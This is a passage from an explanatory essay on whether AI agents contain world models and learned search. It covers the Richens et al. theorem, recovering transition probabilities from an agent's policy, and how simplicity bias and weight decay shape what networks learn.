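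Recent mathematical proofs by AI systems don't settle the disagreement either. Yudkowsky had said that a fairly shallow system might prove a theorem slightly beyond human reach by combining an enormous memory with a very deep search. Ngo had also expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems while falling short of general intelligence.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have since described intelligence as a combination of prediction and steering. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, explains that developers train models to predict by scoring them on the logarithm of the probability they assigned to the truth. Theorists knew long before ChatGPT that this was a good way to score predictions. The score doesn't measure how a system reached its prediction, only how good the prediction is.

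An online discussion, *Context-dependent consequentialism*, presents a gradual view much like Ngo's. Its spectrum runs from a program that repeats a memorised sequence of actions to one that chooses every action by working backwards from the intended outcome. Programs in between memorise increasingly abstract patterns, which lets them handle a wider range of new situations.

### Recovering a world model from a policy

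The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour doesn't require an internal model, because the world is its own best model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove that this can't be right for agents that reliably achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their theorem makes three main assumptions:

- The environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. Each action has fixed probabilities of leading to each next state, and the agent can get from any state to any other. It always sees the full state.
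- A goal is a sequence of up to n subgoals, or a choice between several such sequences.
- For every goal of this kind, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Suppose an action in a certain state leads to a particular next state with probability P. The theorem shows that someone who knows only the agent's policy can estimate P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

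If P is 0.5 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 for goals with 101 subgoals, and 0.0075 for goals with 10,001. An agent that can handle longer goals therefore reveals a more accurate model, even if it often fails.

The proof works by offering the agent choices. Suppose pressing a button opens a door 30% of the time, and a tester gives the agent two ways to succeed over 100 presses. The door must open either at most k times or more than k times. The tester pairs each option with a different first action, so the agent's first move shows which one it chose. A capable agent chooses "more than k" when k is 10 and "at most k" when k is 50. By trying different values of k, the tester finds that the agent switches at around 30, and concludes that the door opens about 30% of the time.

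The theorem is of little use for very rare outcomes, since the error can be large compared with a tiny probability. It also doesn't apply to agents that only have to achieve a goal with their next move. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect behaviour by such an agent may reveal nothing about the probabilities, so the agent doesn't need a world model.

They tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random behaviour, and those with longer records could handle longer goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's third assumption. The researchers could still recover the probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

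Richens and colleagues stress that the theorem doesn't show that an agent uses its model to plan. For example, an agent could act from a table that lists the best action for every combination of goal and history, up to some maximum length. A tester could recover the environment's probabilities from the agent's answers, because whoever filled in the table had to take those probabilities into account. But the agent itself only looks up entries. A program that searched and always gave the same answers would contain exactly the same model by this definition.

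The theorem counts against the idea that an agent could achieve many long goals with a policy that contains no information about how the world works. But it doesn't cover Blockhead or the chess networks, which each pursue only one kind of goal. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the claim to agents that see only part of their environment. Researchers also use the term "world model" loosely. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that they apply it to video generators and learned simulators, and that even a policy can count as containing an implicit one.

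### What training measurably favours

Hubinger and colleagues cite evidence that neural networks tend to fit simple functions to their training data, even when developers add no penalty for complexity. This helps explain why a network might learn a rule instead of a table. But a function is only a pairing of inputs with outputs. Insertion sort and the program that tries every order compute the same function, so a preference for simple functions gives no reason to expect a network to learn one rather than the other.

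Weight decay acts on the parameters themselves, so it could favour one procedure over another that gives identical outputs. In the network that learned addition modulo 113, it helped remove the memorised answers and leave a trigonometric rule. But penalising large parameters is different from penalising long programs. Weight decay doesn't penalise running time either, because every pass through the network takes the same number of operations. A search small enough to fit into those operations adds no running time, but it takes up capacity that other methods could use.

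Training also has to reach a procedure through many small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that a search may be of little use until much of it is in place, so training could have trouble finding it. A single new heuristic, however, can improve a network's answers immediately.

Training produced a limited search in the Sokoban network. But that network has a memory, which Hubinger and colleagues expected to favour search, so the result doesn't show that a preference for simplicity was responsible. To test that, researchers would have to train networks on the same task while varying the weight decay, the number of layers and the memory separately, and have a reliable way to tell which networks search.
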